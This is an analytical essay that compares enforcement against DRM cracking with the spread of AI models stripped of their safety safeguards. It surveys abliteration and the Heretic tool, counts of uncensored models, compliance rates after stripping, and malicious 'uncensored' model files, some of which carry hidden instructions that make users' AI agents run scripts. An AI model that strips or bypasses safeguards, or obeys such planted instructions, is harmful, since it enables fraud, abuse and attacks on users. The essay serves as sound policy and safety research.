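Denuvo, an Austrian company, sells software that publishers build into their games to stop people from running unauthorised copies. Its software is the clearest example of protection that delayed piracy. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated the value of that delay from 86 Denuvo-protected games released on the online shop Steam between 2014 and 2022. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reported that a game cracked in its first week earned about 20% less in total than it would have with its protection intact. The loss was 5% if the protection lasted six weeks and close to zero if it lasted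 twelve.

The comparison works only if crackers do not break certain kinds of game first. If they started with games that were about to lose popularity, for example, a crack would seem to cause a fall in sales that was coming anyway. This is less of a worry because Volckmann found that a game's characteristics did not predict how soon it was cracked, according to Notebookcheck. He concluded that publishers could remove Denuvo after twelve weeks with minimal losses and might even gain customers who dislike it, heise online's *Games* reported.

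Denuvo's protection has sometimes lasted much less than twelve weeks and sometimes much longer, according to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*. Crackers needed about a month to break the first version in 2014. An upgrade then held for about a year and a half, until pirated copies began to appear on release day again in 2017. From 2020 to 2025 most protected games stayed uncracked, apparently because only two people were working on them. Each game could take weeks or months to crack, so Denuvo avoided the "break once, break everywhere" problem that had undone the DVD. In December 2025 a group published a more general method with documentation. Other people applied it to more games, and within months pirated copies of some of the biggest new releases were circulating on the day they went on sale.

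The law played little visible part in those good years. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* reports what appears to be Denuvo's first lawsuit against a cracker in an American court, filed in September 2026. The threat of prosecution may have deterred some skilled people, but how hard Denuvo was to crack is enough to explain why so few did it. Volckmann's figures therefore estimate what a delay in cracking is worth to a publisher, not how much delay the law produces.

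### What the successes have in common

Six conditions, each with exceptions, recur in the cases where enforcement worked: an identifiable operator, paid transactions, dependence on hardware or a central service, action against many targets at once, a legal alternative, and a short period in which delay is worth money.

Courts could find Hotz, Bowser and Tropic Haze, but Denuvo sued a cracker known only as voices38. It accused voices38 of breaking the protection on 26 games, and more cracks had appeared by the time the complaint reached the court. Denuvo had a Discord ID, a Reddit account and seven Steam profiles, but no name. Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam, refused to share user data without a legal order, according to Van der Sar's *Denuvo Asks Court to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Reveals Crypto Transactions*. The court approved subpoenas in October, but by November they had failed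 to identify anyone. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* reported that one of the Steam accounts had disappeared on the day the court approved the subpoenas, and that Denuvo wanted another 90 days to try email and internet providers. The cracker promised to carry on, according to GamesRadar+'s *Facing lawsuit from Denuvo, pirate who cracked the anti-piracy tool*.

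Denuvo's owner went to court to unmask voices38, and the suit frightened DenuvOwO, a different group that released Denuvo cracks, into announcing that it was giving up (Sobiraj, 2026, *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*). Others continued to release cracks (Tagliaferri, 2026, *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti*). The British blocks worked without anyone having to find the people who ran the pirate sites, because the courts could order six well-known internet providers to block the sites instead.

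It helped the authorities that Bowser and Tropic Haze made money, which gave them something to lose and made their operations look like businesses built on other people's games. Galaxus doubted that Tropic Haze could have paid for a long court case even with its monthly income, which may be why it settled so fast. Ryujinx, a rival Switch emulator whose developers made no direct profit from it, was still available after the settlement. Hotz is the exception, because Sony stopped him even though he gave his software away.

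Shutting down a hardware supplier or central service has more effect when it is hard to replace. Team Xecuter needed somebody to make devices, ship them and take payment. A successor to Megaupload would have had to rebuild an enormous collection of files. Kino.to was also a very popular central service, but a rival needed only a new list of links, so closing it achieved little. Yuzu was an intermediate case, because its owners ran a central business but copying the code took no effort.

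The case for targeting many sites at once rests mainly on the British blocks, which differed in more than the number of sites blocked. Netflix launched in Britain in January 2012, only months before the Pirate Bay block, so people who lost that site had less experience of a legal substitute than those who lost 19 sites the following year. Brazil provides a direct counterexample. In November 2015, police there closed a single site, MegafilmesHD, which had about 60 million visits a month. Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025), in *From Bootleg to Binge*, followed 2,557 Brazilian internet users from three months before the raid to three months after it. Those who had used the site increased their visits to similar pirate sites by 20%, but also increased their visits to Netflix by 6%.

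Closing MegafilmesHD had an effect even though the site, like Kino.to, only linked to files. This may have been because the site was convenient for Portuguese speakers. It had a Portuguese interface and mostly offered films in Portuguese or with Portuguese subtitles, which would have made it harder to replace than an English-language site.

When researchers measure success by legal sales, enforcement almost by definition needs a legal alternative to succeed. People must also be able to afford that alternative. In Brazil, students and unemployed people were the least likely to take up Netflix after the raid. Enforcement can also reduce piracy without moving people to legal services. One study found that widespread blocking reduced piracy but did not significantly change the legal viewing habits of people who had used file-sharing networks, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking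 Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds*. That result is a failure for a studio that wants customers, but it is a success if the only aim is to reduce the number of people using an illicit product.

Denuvo could be worth paying for even though crackers often beat it in the end, because big games earn most of their revenue around release and a delay of even a few weeks can protect some of it. A stripped AI model, however, can still do harm long after its release. But enforcement has also worked for products that don't depend on a release period. Streaming services sell access to a whole catalogue, and the British blocks still brought them more visits.

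### How much was due to streaming

Many people think that piracy fell because legal services became cheap and convenient, and that lawsuits and blocks contributed little. Netflix's growth makes this plausible, since it gained 1.9 million British subscribers between 2014 and 2015. Danaher and colleagues estimated that the 2014 block brought all paid services combined 44,000 to 60,000 new subscribers, equal to 2.3% to 3.1% of Netflix's gain.

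The objection does not invalidate the estimates themselves, because the method removes any growth that heavy and light users of pirate sites had in common. In Brazil, the whole panel's time on Netflix rose by about 40% after the raid, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed all of that rise to the raid. Danaher and colleagues instead compared users of MegafilmesHD with people who had never visited it, and attributed to the raid an 11% increase in viewing time among the site's users.

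Streaming could still distort the result if heavy pirates were taking it up faster than everyone else for reasons unrelated to enforcement. The researchers checked for this by comparing heavy and light users in the months before each event. In Brazil and in the 2014 British data, the two groups' visits to paid services had been changing at similar rates. They had not been before the 2012 Pirate Bay block, probably because heavy pirates were the first to try Netflix, so that result deserves less confidence. An advertising campaign aimed at heavy pirates in the same month as a block could also produce a false effect, but it would have had to happen in both 2013 and 2014.

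The method cannot show how long the gains last. Danaher and colleagues found further gains from blocking in a later study, but Danaher acknowledged that these studies cover only a few months and that some users may go back to piracy, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*. The study of widespread blocking found that some users had learned to get round the blocks, which gives some reason to expect such a return. So even if all these estimates are right, streaming could still account for most of a fall in piracy over ten years.

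## How safeguard removal has spread since 2023

In 2023 the people who removed safeguards from AI models were mostly hobbyists with some skill in machine learning. By the end of 2025 a free program could remove them in minutes, and in 2026 a Californian company was selling online access to models stripped of their safeguards. Researchers have tried several times to count these models, and their totals range from about 3,500 to more than 12,000, mainly because they counted different things. Tests show that stripped models answer most of the requests that the originals refuse, but there is very little evidence of anyone using one to complete a serious crime.

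### From retraining to a free program

The first models without safeguards to circulate widely came from hobbyists who retrained open-weight models on collections of questions and answers that contained no refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of the criminal use of such models, gives WizardLM-7B-Uncensored as a prominent example. Retraining required suitable data and hardware and enough knowledge to run it, but not much money. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a fairly large model for less than $200.

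*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., June 2024) reported that refusal depends largely on one identifiable feature of a model's internal activity. Others built on this research to develop abliteration, which changes a model's weights without retraining. No abliterated model existed in 2023, according to NCITE (2026), a counter-terrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha.

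For more than a year, abliteration required knowledge of language models' internals and the skill to adapt code. Then in late 2025, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free program that automates the process, on GitHub. In a Financial Times investigation from May, reprinted in the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), journalists used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. Weidmann told them that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If that is typical, there is now almost no delay between a model's release and the first stripped copy, at least for models that Heretic can handle.

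Heretic became popular quickly. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports that by April 2026 about 17,800 GitHub users had given it a star, which works as a public bookmark, and users had made 1,781 copies of the project. Most of the stars came after February. Orr co-founded Alice, an AI security company.

Weidmann was also working to keep Heretic available if sites such as Hugging Face took down stripped models, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report carried by WYSU. In November 2026, Heretic's original repository was archived on GitHub and became read-only. Within days, other programmers were developing the program from a copy, so its survival no longer depended on its author.

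### What 10a Labs counted

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), published in September 2026, is the most detailed survey of stripped models. The researchers searched Hugging Face for repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. A repository is a page that holds the files for a model, or sometimes several. They used 55 search terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and also went through everything published by 15 prolific producers. They then used GPT-5, an AI model, to classify the 17,727 candidates they found.

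GPT-5 rejected about 30% of the candidates as false hits. The remaining 12,360 repositories were 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 models that blended a stripped model with others, and 178 malicious datasets. A repackaged copy is a stripped model that somebody has converted to another format, usually a compressed one that runs on an ordinary computer. The person converting it does not have to remove any safeguards, because the producer already has.

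Producers and redistributors were mostly different people. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also redistributed. Most producers (61%) published just one stripped model. Redistribution was much more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of all repackaged copies, and the largest alone made 36%, partly in response to public requests. One of the three converts models of every kind, and stripped models make up only 6% of its output. Another has since disappeared from Hugging Face.

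Redistributors made an average of 2.4 copies of each original. They made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, or more than nine per model, and about two per model for the rest. 10a Labs concludes that deleting an original does little to reduce availability, because copies survive under other accounts and on Ollama, a service for downloading models and running them at home. That seems right for popular models, but the average doesn't show how many obscure models have no copies, and 10a Labs did not test what people could still find after a deletion.

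The researchers found that producers published about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055. Just under half of the people who used Heretic stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used retraining.

Heretic probably caused most, but not all, of this increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period, about 180 of the 338 monthly models were made with Heretic, and the other 155 or so still exceeded the old average of 89. Some of those may also have been made with Heretic, since 38% of all originals in the study had no clear sign of which tool the producer had used. Other producers may have become more active because they had more and better open-weight models to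 work on.

The original models increasingly came from China. Chinese models were the basis for 1% of new repositories in the first quarter of 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Most of these Chinese models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. 10a Labs attributes the shift to availability, because producers work on whatever open-weight models are popular and several of the most prolific still prefer Western ones.

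The researchers also examined 44,705 candidate applications on GitHub and identified 1,643 that include a stripped model, recommend one or use one by default. General chatbots made up 37% of these, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs 16% each. The researchers classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. This category included programs for hacking, fraud and writing malware, but also content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards, so it is not limited to crime. They classed the other 75% as ambiguous, because people could use them for good or bad purposes.

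Developers were creating about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth began before Heretic existed and coincided with improvements to Ollama, which 43% of the applications mention in their instructions. Dolphin, a family of stripped models, is used in 30% of the applications, largely because Ollama offers it by default. These developers seem to have cared more about convenience than about how many stripped models they could choose from.

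Some of these figures are less certain than their precision suggests. One AI classifier made a single pass, and nobody checked its decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The study also covered only two platforms, Hugging Face for models and GitHub for applications. It left out private repositories, direct downloads and Chinese sites such as ModelScope. GitHub shows at most 1,000 results for each search, so the study probably undercounts applications in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

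### Why the other counts differ

Sokhansanj's earlier count, published in October 2025, found 8,608 repositories, including both originals and repackaged copies. That search also relied on keywords in names, tags and descriptions. One keyword, "roleplay", can match models built for fiction or companionship even if nobody removed their safeguards.

Lin and colleagues used a different method because many models have incomplete descriptions. They mapped how 17,104 models on Hugging Face descended from one another and which data their makers had trained them on. Starting from 1,218 known uncensored models, they used machine learning to infer which of the others were also uncensored. They identified 11,598 and tested a random sample of 84. All were uncensored, though with a sample that small the error rate could still be a few per cent.

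The count of 11,598, however, includes any model without proper safeguards, even those that never had any. The most downloaded model on the list, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that its developer released without safety training. The count therefore measures how many unguarded models were available, and is a weaker measure of how many people remove safeguards.

Two further figures cover only abliterated models. The NPR report on WYSU said that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. NCITE put the number at more than 5,000 in September. Neither source says whether it counts repackaged copies, and both figures are rounded, so the lower September figure doesn't show a decline.

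Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used Heretic to create more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. The first number is hard to reconcile with the 10a Labs study, whose monthly figures imply that only about 800 original models had been made with Heretic by early March. Production may have accelerated in the spring, when Heretic was becoming better known. Weidmann may also have counted repackaged copies.

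| Source | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Original stripped models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Originals, copies, blends and datasets | 12,360 |
| Sokhansanj | Repositories that matched keywords | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | Models without safeguards, including some that never had them | 11,598 |
| WYSU | Abliterated models listed on Hugging Face | Over 6,000 |
| NCITE | Abliterated models | More than 5,000 |
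| The Irish Times | Models made with Heretic, according to its author | Over 3,500 |

The best evidence of growth is the monthly series from 10a Labs, which uses the same method throughout. Subtracting one of the totals above from another would not give a growth rate.

Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users. Sokhansanj points out that Hugging Face does not publish downloads per person. Someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time they start a new one, which inflates the count. The counts also omit copies that people get elsewhere, and Hugging Face hides or does not track downloads for some repositories. The 13 million downloads of models made with Heretic could come from a much smaller number of people. Downloads are also concentrated among the most popular providers, with the top 5% in Sokhansanj's data accounting for over 60% of the total.

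### How much the stripped models will answer

Alice tested Heretic on five models with safety training, using 110 harmful prompts on topics such as chemical weapons, malware and child exploitation. *One Pass to Break Them All* (Orr, 2026) reports that the models complied with 5.8% of the requests before Heretic removed their safeguards and 98.0% afterwards. One model went from refusing every prompt to complying with every one, so thorough safety training did not protect it. Alice sells AI safety services and benefits if the problem looks serious, but other tests have had similar results. When the Financial Times put the findings to Google, the company called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

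Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models that other people had published. These models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. The prompts differed from Alice's, so the results are not directly comparable. Producers in 2025 used a mixture of methods, and some of their models evidently kept part of their safety training. Size made little difference, since some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models five times as large.

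A model stripped of its safeguards can answer a question about explosives with confident nonsense, and a test that only counts refusals would record that as a success for the attacker. Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, built a benchmark for terrorist misuse to try to measure how useful the answers were as well as whether models complied. Its first run, in July 2026, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, including two stripped models that anyone could download. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

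Even the ordinary models gave meaningful help beyond what a web search would provide in about a third of their responses, and they refused fully in only 57%. When the testers presented the same technical request as research instead of stating a harmful purpose, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. A person who lies about their reasons can therefore get some of what a stripped model provides from an unaltered one. Stripping makes more difference on subjects that developers guard well. For example, the ordinary models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection and other operational matters.

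This pilot tested only two stripped models, which is too few to represent thousands. It also asked single questions without following up. Follow-up questions would probably have made the ordinary models look worse.

### False labels and infected files

The surveys rely heavily on models' names and descriptions, so they will have counted some models whose safeguards were partly or even wholly intact. Anyone can put "uncensored" in a model's name, and Hugging Face does not test the claim before publication. The models that Sokhansanj tested still failed to comply with a fifth of unsafe requests on average.

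Attackers can also use labels such as "uncensored" as bait. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five that contained attacks on the people who downloaded them (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). At least four of the five had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, according to the list in KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). Two of the five hid a program that could give an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. The other three contained hidden instructions meant to make a user's AI agent fetch and run a malicious script.

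One of the infected files carried the name of a prolific producer, although a different account had published it. That would not have looked suspicious, because redistributors routinely republish other people's stripped models. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times, but a download does not mean the attack worked, so the word "victims" in Düzgün's title is an overstatement. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick found that one of the files was still available on Ollama.

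Five repositories out of 3.27 million is a tiny proportion, and the scan looked for particular kinds of attack. Still, the finding suggests that some criminals see people who want models with their safeguards removed as promising targets.

### Stripped models as a paid service

Most stripped models are small. In the 10a Labs study, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards. The most capable open-weight models are far too large for that hardware, so ordinary users cannot run stripped copies of them. A company can run these copies on its own servers for its customers.

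Abliteration, a start-up founded in Palo Alto in 2025, sells this kind of access. Wright (2026) reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that on 31 August the company launched a model based on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai had released earlier that month. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was one of the two models in AISI's hacking tests. Abliteration advertised its version for offensive cybersecurity work and for testing AI agents. It also said that removing the refusals left the model's other abilities unchanged, which matters to customers because removal often does some damage.

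Abliteration's spokesperson said its models would not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. The company can enforce these limits because the models stay on its servers. Even so, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called it alarming that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

In October, Abliteration launched a cheaper version of its "unrestricted AI". Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, noted that the launch came just after researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about seven in ten websites. Website operators were rushing to repair their systems before attackers could exploit the flaws. The article's opening does not connect the service to any attack.

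Venice.ai, a larger service that also offers mainstream models, shows how paid and free distribution reinforce each other. According to 10a Labs, Venice commissioned a model without safeguards from the creator of the Dolphin family, and redistributors then repackaged it 73 times. At least 77 GitHub repositories use either that model or Venice's paid service, and one of them imitates WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. Paid access of this kind was unusual until recently. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models.

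### Evidence of use and harm

Lin and colleagues provide the best evidence that people build stripped and other unguarded models into working services. They identified the models behind 188 web applications and found that 52 used unguarded ones. These 52 offered erotic role-play, unrestricted chat, help with hacking and malicious code. Some of the erotic content involved children, and such output is itself a harm. One service, Muah.AI, reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

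The same researchers found 32 posts about unguarded models on three underground forums. Experienced members were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for WormGPT and similar products, and sharing scripts for doing so. The posts show that criminals are interested and that some of them have the skills, but there were only 32, and they don't show that any crimes followed.

According to a 2026 NPR report on WYSU, a member of a cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another member recommended Heretic. In a chat room that supported Islamic State, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research how much explosive it would take to destroy Trump Tower. Nobody has shown that this person had any explosives or that the answer was correct.

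Demonstrations for politicians have attracted more attention than these cases. In April 2026, researchers from NCITE went to Capitol Hill and let members of Congress question models whose safeguards had been removed. Andrew Garbarino, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. The centre repeated the exercise in September, when a congressional staffer got a description of an attack from a model, then encouragement to go ahead with it. The sessions showed that such models are easy to get and can produce encouragement as well as information, but did not test whether the plans would work.

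Completed attacks are much harder to connect with models stripped of their safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker lists more than 30 real plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI gave operational help. Those totals do not separate stripped models from ordinary chatbots, and people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence even with safeguards in place.

The scarcity of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that stripped models do little harm. A person can run one offline without an account, leaving no record with any company, so investigators may never learn of it unless they seize the computer. Prosecutions also come months or years after the events, and Heretic was only about a year old when its repository closed. Tech Against Terrorism has asked governments to treat stripped models as a major national-security concern and to track how they circulate,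 though this tracking would not show how people use them.

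## Where the comparison with DRM holds and where it fails

The history of digital locks suggests a short argument against banning safeguard removal:

1. Bans did not stop the spread of tools for breaking DRM.
2. Safeguard removal spreads in the same way as those tools.
3. Therefore a ban would not slow the spread of safeguard removal.

Both premises are roughly true, but the conclusion does not follow from them. The bans failed to stop DRM-breaking tools but may still have slowed their spread. Safeguard removal also differs from DRM-breaking in several ways that affect what a ban could do, and a ban's success against the worst harms from AI should be measured differently.

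### Stopping and slowing

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, was pessimistic about DRM. He wrote in *DRM Wars* that every worthwhile song, film and television programme was available on file-sharing networks, and that policymakers had accepted "vague talk about speedbumps" instead of evidence that DRM worked.

Felten was right that the files were available, and DeCSS was available too. But a file can be available to everyone while most people never download it. One could conclude that a ban would not slow safeguard removal only if the earlier bans had made hardly any difference to how many people used the tools or how soon they got them, and the record doesn't show that. Court orders took 321 Studios' software and RealDVD off the market, which left people with no technical knowledge fewer ways to copy a disc.

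The evidence that the bans slowed circumvention is also thin. The best measurements are of pirate sites, not of circumvention tools, and nobody can observe how DeCSS would have spread without the DMCA. So whether a new ban works depends largely on how closely safeguard removal resembles the cases in which enforcement worked, such as those with an identifiable seller or a legal alternative.

### How the two spread alike

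With both DRM and AI safeguards, one skilled person can remove the protection for many others. DeCSS could decrypt every DVD that used the same encryption. Heretic has to process each new model separately, but this can take only minutes, and nobody else has to repeat the work once the altered file is online. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* describes one producer who used Heretic on models from 72 different families in 79 days. Safety training is much closer to DVD encryption in the time it takes to remove than to the best DRM, such as Denuvo's game protection, which took weeks or months to crack for each game between 2020 and 2025.

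Automation also enabled more people to remove protections. DeCSS let people who knew no cryptography unlock and share films, and hundreds of new producers appeared after Heretic's release.

One large redistributor's account has disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says that copies of the account's 936 repackaged models persist elsewhere. In their 2002 paper on the darknet, Biddle and colleagues similarly expected that if lawsuits closed the worldwide file-sharing networks for films and songs, students and families would keep sharing them among themselves. They expected this to be a poorer service, because each person could see only what their own contacts had. A ban that pushed models stripped of safeguards into private groups would similarly leave them available to people who knew whom to ask, but make them harder for everyone else to find.

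### Renewing a lock and recalling a model

DRM vendors can often repair a system after someone breaks it. Biddle and colleagues noted that vendors expected their systems to be broken and designed them to be updated in the field. Satellite broadcasters changed some of their keys every few seconds, so a stolen key soon became useless. Denuvo recovered from its first crack by upgrading its software. An update cannot protect a film that someone has already copied, but it protects later films, so the law only has to slow the spread of each new crack until the next update.

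A developer can put stronger safeguards in its next model, but existing copies of the last one don't change. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

New models make old ones less attractive, so a hobbyist will probably replace last year's model, whose safeguards were removed, with a better one. But the old model is still a danger if it can provide dangerous information. Stronger safeguards in the next release may not last either, since people with the skill to retrain a model can often reverse them, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). On this point, the comparison with DRM makes a ban on safeguard removal look more effective than it is, because publishers whose lock was broken could put a new one on their next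 product.

### A key on a shirt and a model on a server

Large AI models are harder to share than a DRM key. The AACS key was short enough for a protester to print on a shirt. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would take up 1.4 terabytes even if compressed to half a byte per parameter.

Downloading that much is tedious but possible. At 100 megabits a second it would take about 31 hours, not much longer than the film studios' expert needed in 2000 to prepare and swap one film. Running the model is much harder, because it needs far more memory than a home computer has. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore predicts that misuse risk from the largest models will be concentrated among well-resourced actors.

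Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, is less reassured. In *Guardrails Under Test* he calls size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because the barrier disappears once somebody with enough hardware runs a model stripped of its safeguards for paying customers. Researchers have removed the safeguards from Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, so size does not prevent removal. Stokel-Walker reported that by November 2026 Hugging Face was hosting a version of the newer Kimi K3.1 that its maker called "unrestricted".

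But a company that rents out a model with its safeguards removed needs servers, customers and a way to take payment. It looks more like 321 Studios than like the volunteers who mirrored DeCSS, and a court could act against it for the same reasons. Hadley worries about a service run from a country whose government tolerates it.

Small models don't need expensive machines. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes, less than the film on many DVDs, and runs on a laptop. The comparison with DRM holds well for models of this size, which are the ones people most often strip of safeguards. It fails for the largest models, because a few suppliers with expensive machines may decide how many people can use a stripped copy.

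### Who would sue

Where the DMCA's bans worked, they did so largely because companies with money wanted to enforce them. Film studios, Sony and Nintendo hired lawyers because they expected circumvention to cost them sales. *CD DRM* describes the aims of copy protection on music discs as purely economic, since Bob may buy a disc if Alice cannot copy hers for him.

The developer of an open-weight model has already given it away, so it loses no sale when someone shares a copy with the safeguards removed, and it may even gain a user for its family of models. It may be embarrassed or lose some customers for its paid services, but neither is likely to justify years of litigation against hobbyists. The people who suffer are those who are defrauded or depicted in sexual images, and they will rarely know which model the offender used, let alone who removed its safeguards.

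*CD DRM* describes a milder version of this problem in the music industry. The start-ups that sold copy protection had less to lose from a disaster than the record labels that bought it, so they tolerated more security risk. A label could at least question its supplier closely or choose another, whereas a fraud victim has no contract with a model's developer. A ban on removing safeguards would therefore depend on regulators and prosecutors much more than the DMCA did, and they would have to find the money and motivation that the studios already had.

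### The missing equivalent of streaming

Streaming gave people who lost access to a pirate site a legal alternative. Years earlier, Biddle and colleagues had advised sellers to compete with the darknet on convenience and low cost, and Netflix did roughly that.

People who want a stripped model have already rejected the obvious legal substitute, the original model, which is just as free and often works better. Some are novelists, security testers or people tired of pointless refusals, and developers could win some of these users back with models that refuse fewer harmless requests. But nobody can offer a lawful substitute to someone who wants help with a fraud, so better legal products might shrink the audience for stripped models while leaving most of the offenders in it. This is a guess, since measurements of why people choose stripped models, or what would make them switch, are hard to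 find.

### Average use and the worst user

Felten argued in *DRM, and the First Rule of Security Analysis* that anyone who designs a lock has to decide what it is meant to prevent. If it is meant to keep songs from spreading worldwide, as they did on Napster, it must be perfect, because one unlocked copy is enough to start the spread. If it is meant to keep ordinary customers from making copies for their friends, a lock that most of them can't break is good enough, but the designer has to accept that the file-sharing networks will have the song anyway. Felten complained that supporters of DRM talked about worldwide leaks while building locks that could stop only casual copying.

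Copyright owners can accept the more modest aim because their loss is the sum of many individual lost sales. A measure that turns a tenth of pirates into customers is worth about ten times as much as one that turns a hundredth. It doesn't matter much which pirates start buying, and the most stubborn ones would probably never have paid.

Some harms from stripped models, including fraud and sexual images made without consent, also grow with the number of users. But the worst harms, such as a biological attack or the sabotage of a power grid, could come from a single user, and the people most likely to manage such an attack are also the hardest to deter. Preventing these attacks is an even more demanding test than the one Felten set for DRM, because a leaked song costs the label little until many people download it.

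Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), sorts attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A broken download link mainly stops people who are short of skill or time, and will delay someone with six months and a competent friend by only an afternoon.

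### A worked example

Suppose that 100,000 casual users and 100 determined ones want a stripped model, and that a measure such as a ban or a wave of takedowns deters 90% of the casual users and 5% of the determined ones. All figures in this example are illustrative.

For common harms, assume that one in a hundred casual users who get a stripped model commits one offence with it each year, such as a fraud or a fake sexual image of a real person, and that every determined user commits one a year. For catastrophic harms, assume that casual users cannot cause one and that each determined user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one each year.

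| | Without the measure | With the measure | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a stripped model | 100,100 | 10,095 | 90% |
| Common offences in a year | 1,100 | 195 | 82% |
| Chance of a catastrophe in a year | 1.00% | 0.95% | 5% |

The measure prevents 905 common offences a year, which would be a major success by the standards of copyright enforcement, but it hardly changes the chance of a catastrophe. If a government truthfully announced a 90% fall in the use of stripped models, the public could easily overestimate how much safer it had become.

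A fall of 5% may still be worth having, though it would not justify relaxing other precautions. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, cutting its annual probability from 1.00% to 0.95% would save an average of 500 lives a year.

The gap between the two results comes from how dangerous a casual user is compared with a determined one. Let *r* be the harm that an average casual user does, divided by the harm that an average determined user does. The share of the harm that the measure prevents is then

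(90,000*r* + 5) / (100,000*r* + 100)

In the fraud example, *r* is 0.01, and the formula shows the measure preventing 82% of the harm. If casual users can do no harm, *r* is zero and the measure prevents 5%. If *r* is 0.001, casual users as a group are as dangerous as determined users as a group, and the measure prevents 47.5%. So the measure could be valuable even for catastrophes if a casual user were a thousandth as dangerous as a determined one.

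Nobody can estimate *r* well for catastrophes, because there have been so few. *Beyond the Binary* (February 2026) noted that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against treating that as evidence of safety.

The fraud figure is probably too optimistic because it assumes that people who give up on a stripped model also give up on the offence, when many could use something else. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by a European watchdog in which seven of nine leading image tools on the platform would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Someone who can use one of those tools does not need to strip a model first.

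### Does friction matter?

People who favour making stripped models harder to get can reply that most offenders are not experts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards themselves, but that highly motivated users remain a concern. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model on their own, but that this is a long way from offering stripped models to everyone.

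Friction may also deter some of the most dangerous people. Hadley accepts other researchers' finding that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to obtain. This worries him because a stripped model fits that description. It is also a reason to think that making such models expensive, awkward and hard to find would deter some terrorists. The 5% in the example could therefore be too low for people who are determined to commit violence but not especially interested in computers.

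The strongest objection is that this friction works only because getting past it takes skill, and AI keeps reducing the skill needed. Removing safeguards used to take deep expertise, as NPR noted, and now a free program does it. If the next general-purpose assistant can find a surviving copy or carry out the removal on request, a takedown that deters 90% of casual users today might deter only half of them in a few years. With the other assumptions unchanged, the fall in common offences would shrink from 82% to 46%.

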